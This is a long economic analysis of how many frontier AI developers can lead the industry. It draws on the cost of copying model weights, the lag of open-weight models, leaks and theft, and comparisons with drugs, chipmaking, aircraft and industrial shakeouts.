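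A model file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Amazon's Ergo has about a trillion weights, according to *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026). At one byte each, that is a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can move in about 13 minutes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), so at one byte each it would take 37 minutes. Developers can also store each weight in less than a byte. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fits 304 billion weights into 167 gigabytes, as Willison (2026) notes, and would take just over two minutes.

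Copying is also cheap. Moving a terabyte out of a cloud costs $90 at the 9 cents per gigabyte assumed earlier.

Physical plants take years to duplicate, even when the original owner does it. TSMC announced a fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began high-volume production there in late 2024, using a process it was already running in Taiwan. Airbus agreed in 2006 to open another A320 assembly line, in Tianjin, China, and delivered the first plane from it in 2009, even though the factory only put together large sections shipped from Europe. Copying an enrichment plant from stolen designs is slower still. A. Q. Khan brought centrifuge designs home to Pakistan around the end of 1975, and the country did not make weapons-grade uranium until the early 1980s.

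More money can't speed up the production of EUV chipmaking machines much. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects ASML to make only about 100 of them in 2030. AI companies could profitably use far more, but suppliers such as Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, expand slowly.

### What a copy lets its owner do

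Having a model's weights is only one of four abilities that people tend to run together when they talk about who "has" advanced AI.

| Ability | What it takes besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Holding the model | Storage |
| Running it for many users | Large numbers of chips, and electricity |
| Improving it | Some chips, training data and a few skilled people |
| Training the next frontier model | Research knowledge, new data and an enormous number of chips |

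Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on a small scale with modest equipment. They need to know its architecture, or how the weights fit together, but RAND thinks a thief might infer that from the weights. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for a model of Ergo's size. The server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a university or a criminal gang could afford.

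Serving a model to the public is much harder, and even its developer may not manage it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). It planned to release the weights by the end of that month, which would let other companies run the model on their own chips.

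Companies don't need much expertise to sell access to a model whose weights they can download. Dylan Patel says that anyone can rent a rack of chips, download Kimi's weights and some free software, and earn more than the chips cost to rent. But he puts the rental cost at $10–15 million a year for each megawatt of computing capacity, and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than 5,000 megawatts each by the end of 2026. At that price, a thief who wanted to serve all of Anthropic's customers with a stolen copy of Claude would need $50 billion or more a year.

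Improving a model is cheap by comparison. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers produced many specialized versions of LLaMA after Meta gave them the model in 2023. Stanford researchers made one of these, Alpaca, for less than $600. The same techniques can do harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that someone who obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards and pass the result on. The number of people or groups who hold the weights therefore matters a great deal for misuse, even when none of them could build a better model.

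Copying a model's weights doesn't provide the chips or all the knowledge needed to train the next frontier model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that a lab's methods are spread across its code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The weights reveal only some of those methods, and developers who publish their weights usually keep the rest secret. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found none that included the full recipe for the training data.

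This is why thousands of organisations can have a good model while the number of leaders stays at three. For example, a company that has downloaded every Kimi model still depends on Moonshot to release the next one.

The separation would weaken if AI models did most AI research. A state with plenty of chips could steal a lab's best internal model and use thousands of copies to develop a successor. The copies would supply some of the expertise the state lacked, although experiments would still require chips.

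### Release, leaks and theft

Weights spread mostly because their developers publish them. None of the three leaders publishes the weights of its best models, though OpenAI and Google have released weaker open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma. So the models anyone can download come mainly from followers, and the important question is how far those models are behind the leaders' best.

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. The gap has not clearly narrowed over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

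Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models an average of about three months behind the frontier in October 2025 and four months behind in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity the gap was 6–7 months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of 4–7 months for two slightly older models, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two groups use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap grew again in the autumn.

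The choice of test matters because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8–10 months behind on tests with private ones. Raschka's figure of three months may therefore understate how far behind Kimi is.

Some evidence also suggests the gap could close. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. In September, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But small differences between two fitted trends are unreliable, and the gap has persisted through several earlier periods when open models seemed to be catching up.

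Leaks can also spread weights. Meta at first offered LLaMA only to researchers who applied, but within about a week of the announcement someone had posted the weights online. Five months later, Meta released LLaMA's successor to the public. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a compressed copy of a model that Mistral had been showing to a few clients. Neither leak produced a new leader. RAND counts one definite case, and possibly a second, of a top model of its day leaking permanently.

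Theft could have a larger effect than release, because a thief might take a leader's best model, even one never offered to customers. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 kinds of attack and five levels of protection, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose head co-wrote the RAND study. The possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states. *AI Security Priorities* calls protection against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

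Model weights are easier to protect because the files are large and a lab can limit how fast data leaves the computers that store them. At 10 megabits per second, copying out a terabyte would take more than nine days, which gives the lab much more time to notice. Most employees don't need direct access to the weights, so a lab can let them use the model without letting them copy it. Research methods are harder to protect because an employee can remember an idea and tell a friend.

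The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case seems to have become public since. This is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because a government that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the lab might not know about it.

A secret theft would also affect the leaders differently from a public release. A thief who wanted to stay hidden couldn't openly sell the model, so the lab would lose few customers. The thief's government would have a frontier model for military or intelligence work, but the model would fall behind within months unless the thief could steal the next one or improve the stolen one. Having the model would not make that government a leader as this report uses the term.

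### What free copies do to the developers

A lab pays for its research by charging more than its models cost to run. Free copies threaten that margin.

Copying can increase the number of organisations that have advanced AI while reducing the number that develop it. In the earlier example, a market worth $400 billion a year could support four firms with fixed costs of $25 billion each. If free copies cut the leaders' revenue to $100 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, the free-entry formula, √(S/F), gives two firms. If all four stayed, each would earn $6.25 billion a year before its fixed cost and lose almost $19 billion after it.

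The labs could respond by spending less. If each cut its fixed cost to $6.25 billion, the formula would again give four firms, but they would improve their models more slowly, and the number of leaders would not show this slowdown.

It is uncertain how much revenue the leaders would lose. One investor told Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries. In the same article, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. If both figures held, and a frontier query cost 50 cents and an open-model query one cent, 100 queries would cost $3.45 in total. The frontier labs would handle only five of them but receive $2.50, or 72% of the spending.

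The labs would have earned $50 by answering all 100 queries at full price. But customers wouldn't have sent that many at that price, so the labs would lose less than this suggests.

The leaders can also keep moving to harder work. Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Results so far support this. Open models have been only months behind for over two years, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue has grown about as fast as training costs. A fall from $400 billion to $100 billion would probably require free models that were almost as good as the best ones at most of the work people pay for.

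Developers who give away their weights also have to pay for training. When another company hosts Kimi, much of the revenue goes to the host. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) therefore treats the long-term prospects of open models as more a question of economics than of technical ability. Amazon and Nvidia have a way to pay for training, because cheap models increase demand for the computers Amazon rents out and the chips Nvidia sells. If model prices fell sharply, the remaining developers might be mostly companies like these, plus labs with government support. This would change which developers lead, but would not necessarily reduce their number.

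### Can released models help newcomers?

The opposing view is that free weights increase the number of developers by giving newcomers a starting point. A start-up can adapt an open model, sell a product and hire researchers before it pays for its own large training run.

To start working with customers quickly, Mistral built a model, which leaked in January 2024, by training Meta's Llama 2 further. Mistral also trained models from scratch, and in July 2026 one investor listed it among ten labs working at scale. Free model weights also help people with very little money, such as the university researchers whose adapted Meta model reached Arena's top five in 2023.

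In May 2023, a leaked memo by a Google engineer took this argument further, claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant protection against competition from open models. Vipra and Korinek disagreed because they thought training costs would keep most competitors away from the frontier. So far they have been right about the frontier, where all three leaders keep their best weights private. The engineer was more accurate about the rest of the market. Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models, but many more developers of open ones.

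Released weights mostly lower the cost of becoming a follower. By the time a newcomer has improved a model that was three months behind, the leaders have usually built better ones. To overtake them, the newcomer has to pay for a frontier training run like everyone else. Mistral is still well behind the leaders.

Released models could matter more if a newcomer found a much better way to improve existing models. It could then start from a decent released model instead of training one from scratch. But the leading labs now spend so much on reinforcement learning that improving a model to their standard is also expensive.

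### Drugs are also easy to copy

Medicines resemble AI models more closely than chips or aircraft do in that they cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy. Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen (2016) estimated that each new drug costs its developer $2.6 billion, including spending on failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Olivier Wouters and colleagues (2020) used public data and estimated a median of about $1 billion. A company that makes a generic copy of an existing drug usually has to spend only a few million dollars to show that the copy works in the same way.

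When enough companies do this, the original developer's margin disappears. In a 2019 analysis, the US Food and Drug Administration found that prices fall by more than 95% once six or more companies make a generic. Yet dozens of companies still develop new drugs, and even the largest has less than a tenth of world sales.

Patents are a large part of the reason. A patent lasts 20 years from application, and after trials and approval a developer typically has 12 to 14 years in which nobody else may sell the drug. Edwin Mansfield (1986) asked 100 American companies which of their recent inventions they would not have brought to market without patents. Drug companies said this of 65% of their inventions, electrical equipment companies of 4%, and car companies of none. These were the companies' own judgments, and drug companies may have overstated their reliance on patents because they benefit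 from strong ones, but the difference between industries is very large.

From 1972 to 2005, India granted no patents on drugs themselves, only on ways of making them. Indian companies became some of the world's largest producers of cheap copies but discovered very few new drugs. India was poor and might have discovered few in any case. Still, AI could turn out similarly, with many companies or states holding copies of model weights and few developing new models.

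There are many drug companies partly because of patents, but also because the industry consists of many separate markets. A treatment for asthma doesn't compete with one for breast cancer, so a company can survive by succeeding in one or two markets. An AI model can be used in thousands of markets at once. If a patent gave one lab the sole right to sell models of a certain ability for 12 years, the result might be closer to a monopoly than to the drug industry.

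### What AI has in place of patents

AI companies get patents, but these give them little protection. Google patented parts of the transformer, but every leading lab uses transformers. Patent holders also struggle to prove that a rival used a particular method inside its data centre. Instead, the labs rely mainly on secrecy, speed, contracts and the scarcity of chips.

Secrecy works better for AI than for drugs, because a lab can keep the weights on its own computers and sell only the model's answers, while a chemist can analyse the molecule in any pill on sale. Rivals can still train models on those answers. Several Chinese labs have done so on a large scale, according to a joint advisory from three American government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026).

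A lab that moves quickly has a few months before anyone can download an equal model. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until an equal one is available for free. The lab loses $2 billion if its lead lasts three months and makes $2 billion if it lasts seven. A difference of a few months, well within the range of current estimates, can decide whether a model pays for itself.

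Holding back a new model for safety reasons uses up some of that time. Dylan Patel argues that when labs don't release their best models, their revenue per megawatt can stall or fall because other companies' models become competitive again. American law can extend a drug patent to make up for some of the time lost in trials and review, but AI labs have no equivalent.

Contracts give some protection to developers who publish their weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open that require companies selling access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. This is similar to charging a generic drug maker a royalty. But courts haven't tested most of these terms, and Lambert says that similar rules about displaying a model's name have largely failed. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone sell its models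 without paying. Contracts also don't bind someone who steals a model. A lab can sue a thief it can identify, but it can't make a leaked model secret again.

The shortage of chips may be the leading companies' strongest protection. By Dylan Patel's estimate, Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt of computing capacity that costs $10–15 million. It can therefore afford to pay far more for chips than a company running free weights, whose customers could easily get the same model elsewhere. Patel estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking about 30% of the computing capacity added in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. If they pushed the price up to $40 million per megawatt, free weights would become much more expensive to run, and many companies that now make money by hosting Kimi would lose money.

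## What the industries share and where they differ

Frontier AI is easier to copy than any of the seven older technologies. The table lists several other differences. Chipmaking has one leader here because only TSMC makes the best chips in large numbers with good yields.

| Technology | Leaders | Unit | Growth of fixed cost | Follow time | Role of states | Ease of copying | What changed the structure |
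|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips | 1 | Firm | 11–13% a year | About 5 years (SMIC) | Subsidies, export controls | Hard: know-how is tacit | Foundries; costs outgrew sales |
| Large airliners | 2 | Firm | Perhaps threefold in 40 years | 8 years | Paid for Airbus | Hard: needs production experience | Subsidy, failures, a merger |
| Nuclear weapons | 9 | State | Unclear | Median 22 years | Total | Designs spread, material didn't | Alliances and a treaty slowed entry |
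| Space launch | 1 | Firm | Jumped with reusable rockets | 10 years | Early customer; pays for national rockets | Hard, though anyone can watch | Reuse and Starlink |
| Supercomputers | 3 | State | Little since 2002 | A few years | Buyer | Easy: vendors sell them | Each new machine |
| Mainframes | 1 | Firm | One huge jump in the 1960s | 11 years | Antitrust suit | Possible, but IBM set the design | Minicomputers and PCs |
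| Cloud computing | 3 | Firm | Rose with the market | 2 years to enter | Regulator | Hard: data centres and engineering | Demand for AI chips |
| Frontier AI | 3 | Firm | About threefold a year | 3 to 7 months | Export controls, some funding | Minutes for a model, much longer for a lab | Still changing |

Some of these entries are rough. The aircraft figure compares the planned cost of the A300 with the actual cost of the 787, and the follow times measure different things. For mainframes, the follow time runs from IBM's announcement of System/360 to Amdahl's first compatible machine.

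The growth of fixed costs doesn't predict the number of leaders. Fixed costs barely rose in supercomputing and tripled every year in AI, yet both industries have three leaders. This fits the free-entry formula, in which costs matter only relative to what customers spend.

Follow time, meaning how long rivals take to follow the leader, is a better guide to the number of leaders. The three technologies with one leader have follow times of 5 to 11 years, while rivals entered cloud computing within two years and reach the AI frontier within months. This pattern is partly true by definition, because a company that needs ten years to catch up isn't a leader in the meantime. Nuclear weapons are an exception, with the longest follow time and the most leaders, because a state that has built a bomb doesn't have to keep up with anyone afterwards.

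Governments mostly increased the number of leaders. They funded Airbus, helped keep Intel at the leading edge and bought supercomputers that no company would have built otherwise. They reduced the number mainly by stopping other countries from becoming leaders, through export controls or promises to protect allies.

The companies that changed these industries usually did something their established rivals didn't. TSMC made chips only for other firms, SpaceX landed its boosters, and DEC sold small computers to laboratories. Airbus competed most directly with its rivals, but its first plane was also a size that nobody else offered.

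### A base rate that moves with one decision

In order, the seven counts are 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 9, so the median is 2. If Samsung and Intel count as leaders in chipmaking too, the median is 3. People do disagree about this. The newsletter writer tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, puts only TSMC at the frontier. Other reasonable choices also change the result:

| Choice | Counts in order | Median | Mean |
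|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 9 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Three chipmakers | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 9 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Only the two largest nuclear arsenals | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Ten states with their own rockets, instead of SpaceX | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 9, 10 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Only the five industries where the leaders are firms | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1.6 |

The last row is arguably the fairest comparison for AI companies, and it gives a monopoly. But if we counted three chipmakers, the median of those five industries would be 2.

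Seven cases would leave a wide margin of error even if everybody agreed on the counts. If they were a random sample of costly, strategic technologies, each would have an even chance of being above or below the true median. The chance that at most one of the seven is below it would be 1 in 16, as would the chance that at most one is above it. The true median would therefore lie between the second-lowest and second-highest counts at least seven times in eight. Those counts are 1 and 3, a range from monopoly to the present situation.

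### Famous cases are concentrated cases

However, people think of TSMC, Boeing and SpaceX as comparisons for AI partly because each dominates its field, so the seven technologies aren't a random sample.

Choosing examples because they come to mind can badly distort a base rate. Suppose 10 of 40 costly technologies have three leaders or fewer. If each of those 10 is six times as likely to come to mind as each of the others, two-thirds of the examples people think of will be concentrated, although the true share is a quarter. Drug development, airlines and power generation all have high fixed costs and many firms, and any of them could have been on the list. The bias does less harm to the explanations, since rockets, for example, are hard to copy whether or not anyone chose them for that reason.

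A better method is to start with a new product and follow every company that ever made it. The economist Steven Klepper (not the Gernot Klepper who wrote about Airbus) spent much of his career doing this.

### How new industries shed their firms

A **shakeout** is a sharp fall in the number of producers after an early rush to enter. The figures below cover American makers. The car and television figures come from Klepper (2003), in *The Geography of Organizational Knowledge*, and the tyre figures come from Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*. The last column is calculated from their counts.

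| Product | Industry began | Most firms | Later | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1895 | 272 in 1909 | 9 in 1941 | 10% |
| Tyres | 1896 | 278 in 1922 | 49 in 1950 | 6% |
| Televisions | 1946 | 105 in 1949 | About 30 in 1969 | 6% |

725 firms entered the car industry and 177 made televisions. Only three American television makers were left by 1989, but by then they had also faced two decades of foreign competition. The number of leading-edge chipmakers fell by about 13% a year between 2002 and 2015, faster than the number of firms in any of these other industries.

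The leaders pulled ahead long before the other firms left the market. Ford and General Motors made 38% of American cars in 1911, two years after the number of carmakers peaked. With Chrysler, they made over 80% by the 1930s. In tyres, the same four companies dominated from the start, while hundreds of others entered and left the market. So the total number of producers is a poor guide to the number of leaders, and AI could still have dozens of developers for years while the same three companies lead.

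Klepper's explanation is that research is worth more to a bigger firm. In his model, a firm's unit cost in a given year is

unit cost = c − a × g(r)

where c is the cost common to all firms, r is what the firm spends on research, g(r) is how far that spending can lower costs, and a is how good the firm is at research. A process that saves $1 per unit is worth $10 million to a company making 10 million units, but only $1 million to one making a tenth as many. The larger company therefore spends more on research, gets lower costs and grows further. Prices fall as the large firms expand, until the small ones can't make a profit.

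In the model, everyone can copy last year's improvements for free. A shakeout still happens because the larger firm earns more from each improvement during the year before rivals copy it. AI could therefore still consolidate despite fast copying. Large firms in the model don't take over at once because growing quickly is expensive, for example in finding customers and training staff. This constraint is weaker in AI, where a lab can rent more chips and serve new customers within weeks. On the other hand, demand in the model is fixed, whereas AI revenue has been growing about threefold a year.

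A rush of new companies into an industry can be followed by a sharp fall in the number of firms, as happened with tyres. Between 1917 and 1922, 249 firms entered the tyre industry, attracted by a more durable design called the cord tyre, which rose from 10% of sales to nearly half in those five years and to nearly all by 1925. But the established leaders also did more research on cord tyres, and over 56% of the new firms closed within five years. The number of tyre makers fell by more than half between 1922 and 1929, even though output kept growing. In AI, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47 in a little over two years. This could be the start of a lasting, crowded market, or a similar fall could follow.

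Economists disagree about the cause of the tyre shakeout. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), by Jovanovic and MacDonald, attributes it to a single machine, the Banbury mixer of 1916, which made large factories more efficient. Buenstorf and Klepper use patents and records of who made cord tyres to argue that the new cord design mattered more. If a single machine could cause the shakeout, a single invention that favours very large labs might also quickly reduce the number of AI labs.

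### Are shakeouts normal?

*Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) says that shakeouts are common in new industries, and *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) says that most industries have one. According to the Open University's *Live fast, die young*, only 20% of the companies that had ever made PCs were still making them by 1999, and most had lasted five years or less.

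But Klepper's best-known examples also have a selection problem. Klepper and Simons studied cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin, all of which had sharp shakeouts. The number of American laser makers, by contrast, rose for 35 years, because different kinds of laser suited different customers and a small firm could specialise in one. It then halved within about ten years.

The laser industry is an exception that is important for AI. A market of separate niches can support many firms for decades and still consolidate later if one product starts to serve most niches. General-purpose AI models already serve many kinds of customers, so AI seems closer to the laser industry's later stage than to its first 35 years.

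### Will AI settle down before it transforms the economy?

These industries took decades to consolidate. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the AI industry will be eight years old at the end of 2030. At that age, the car industry was still six years away from its peak number of companies, and the tyre industry was 18 years away. The number of television makers had begun to fall, but took another 15 years to reach about 30. Even if the number of AI developers fell at the rate chipmakers did, about 26 of 47 would remain after four years.

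Transformative AI, which could do most of the work that people now do, could arrive sooner than that. Dwarkesh Patel estimated on his podcast that the number of AI workers a leading lab can run is growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab with the equivalent of 10 million workers today would have a billion in two years, and perhaps more than the world's population by the end of the decade. This assumes the models become good enough to do whole jobs, which he says they aren't yet.

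Calendar years may be the wrong measure, though. Jovanovic and Tse compared eight products, including penicillin, zippers and televisions, and found that the shakeout came earlier where prices fell faster. They suggest that firms tend to leave when their equipment needs replacing, because that is when staying requires a large new investment. Better equipment keeps pushing prices down, until an old machine no longer earns enough to cover its upkeep. If T is the age at which this happens, their model gives

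(r + c)(r + g)/c = g × e^(−rT) + r × e^(gT)

where r is the interest rate, c is the yearly upkeep as a share of the machine's price, and g is the rate of technical progress. With interest at 5% and upkeep at 10%, progress of 5% a year gives a replacement age of 19 years. Progress of 50% a year brings it down to just over four.

Eight products are too few to establish a law, but the reasoning applies well to AI. Every year or so, a lab has to decide whether to pay for another generation of models, which gives it many more chances to drop out than Lockheed had. Chipmaking went from about two dozen firms to six or fewer in six generations of technology, and six generations of AI models might take only five or six years.

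It is therefore quite possible that AI will transform the economy while the AI industry's structure is still changing. In that case, the number of leaders at the time matters much more for safety than the number the industry would eventually have reached. Today's count of three is then better evidence of how many there will be than the median of industries that had decades to settle.

### Three forecasts beside the base rate

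In AI, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures instead of predicting one. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a crash like those of the American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals.

| Source | Number of leaders it suggests | What has to happen |
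|---|---|---|
| Median of the seven cases | 2 or 3 | AI behaves like a hand-picked set of industries |
| Dylan Patel | 2, perhaps 3 | Two labs keep outbidding everyone for chips |
| Gahntz | From a few to many | Depends on the cost of models and how interchangeable they are |
| Wheeler | Probably fewer than now | A crash comes before regulators act |

Only Patel names the leaders, so the other numbers involve some interpretation. Amodei's forecast of "three, maybe four" is the closest to the present count.

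### Can two labs outbid everyone else?

Patel argues that OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from a feedback loop in which high earnings per chip let them outbid others for more chips, which help them build better models. He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to just over 200.

The two labs would probably still have less than half of that when measured in gigawatts. Patel's forecast depends on newer chips doing more with the same power. The table uses his estimates for the labs' share, but its yearly doubling of performance per watt is an assumption, and its figure for capacity before 2026 is inferred from his total.

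| Period | World adds | Two labs take | Performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 50 GW | 4 GW | 0.5 |
| 2026 | 30 GW | 9 GW | 1 |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 22.5 GW | 2 |
| 2028 | 70 GW | ? | 4 |

On these numbers, the labs would need about 40 of the 70 gigawatts added in 2028, or 58%, to have half of the world's usable computing power. That share is higher than what they are taking now, but not absurd.

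Patel himself sees obstacles. To get 70% or more of the new capacity in 2028, he thinks the labs would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, but he expects most deals to be below $20 million even at the end of 2027. Google, Meta and Amazon would also have to be willing to sell. He expects about $5 trillion of the $11 trillion invested from 2024 to 2029 to be borrowed, which could push up interest rates and slow construction. Governments might also stop the labs from releasing their best models.

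The weakest step in Patel's forecast is from computing power to leadership. He says that most leading Chinese labs have only 100–200 megawatts each, compared with more than 5,000 for Anthropic by the end of 2026, yet they aren't far behind. One reason is that a final training run needs far less than a lab's total capacity. Patel puts the main run for Anthropic's Mythos model at under 200 megawatts for about two months, while experiments and customers use much of the lab's remaining capacity. Two labs could therefore have most of the world's chips while several others stayed within three months of them. Patel expects computing power to matter more once AI does much of the research, so his forecast depends on that happening by 2028.

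He also considers Meta and SpaceX the only plausible candidates for third place, because they are building capacity without promising it to customers. That leaves out Google, which briefly had the top model on the Intelligence Index this autumn.

### Cheap or expensive, interchangeable or different

Gahntz, a fellow at Mozilla, asks how much money it will take to build a competitive model and how interchangeable models will become.

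| | Interchangeable models | Models that differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to build** | Generic AI | Specialized Frontiers |
| **Expensive to build** | Brent Crude AI | Big AI |

In Generic AI, costs fall sharply and many companies catch up, as makers of generic drugs do when a patent expires. In Specialized Frontiers, general-purpose models are similar, but companies with their own data lead in particular fields. Big AI continues the present trend, in which each generation of models needs more money, data and computing power. Brent Crude AI, named after a type of oil, has a few very large producers selling nearly the same product. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the leading labs' current valuations, and that suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios.

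This is a useful way to organise the question, but the two variables aren't independent. If models are interchangeable, a Bertrand price war would push prices so low that nobody could recover the cost of an expensive training run. Brent Crude AI would be stable only if something kept prices up. Oil producers can't pump unlimited amounts, and a chip shortage could limit AI companies in the same way. If chips became plentiful, this scenario would probably turn into a monopoly or a market where governments and chip sellers paid for training.

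Specialized Frontiers also needs something to protect each speciality. tmychow compares it with firms that trade financial assets with their own money. A few firms lead in each type of asset, and they protect their methods with contracts that can stop employees from joining a rival for up to three years. California, where many AI researchers work, doesn't enforce such contracts. Around the time of GPT-4.5, half of the models that reached the top five on OpenRouter, a service that offers many labs' models, stayed there for three weeks or less. So a lead in one field would have to come from data that rivals can't get, since a better method wouldn't stay secret for long.

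### What a crash would do

American railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Fortune (2026) reports that railway spending peaked at $400 million a year in the early 1870s, nearly 5% of GDP. Dylan Patel puts AI investment at a little over $1 trillion in 2026, equal to about 3% of American GDP, though not all of it is spent in the United States.

A crash could consolidate the AI industry. If a company borrows $10 billion to build data centres and its revenue then falls short, its lenders may sell the data centres for $3 billion to a richer competitor, which can then charge less than companies that paid full price. Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks regulators could prevent this consolidation by acting before the crash.

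The forecast depends on a crash. Fortune notes that investors used to be reassured that big technology companies paid for much of the AI boom out of profits. The journalist Derek Thompson points out another difference: the government financed the transcontinental railways from the start. But Patel says the big cloud companies now spend all the cash they generate and borrow more, so the AI boom is starting to look more like the railways.

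Concentration may not require a crash, either. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the owners of AI infrastructure could come out ahead through lasting profits or by consolidating after a bust. It also suggests that open-weight models could outlive a crash and help newcomers, much as other companies can reuse what a failed builder leaves behind.

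The railway comparison is weakest on acquisitions, because a surviving company would gain less from buying a failed lab than from buying a bankrupt railway. Railway track stays useful for decades, but a lab's best model is out of date within months and its chips within a few years, and its researchers can leave for any company that is hiring.

It also isn't clear that the survivors would be today's leaders. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, May 2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of models. OpenAI still loses billions of dollars a quarter and depends on investors, so a crash could remove it from the frontier while Google, Meta and Amazon kept going on income from advertising, shopping and cloud services. That might leave two leaders, or three if Meta took OpenAI's place.
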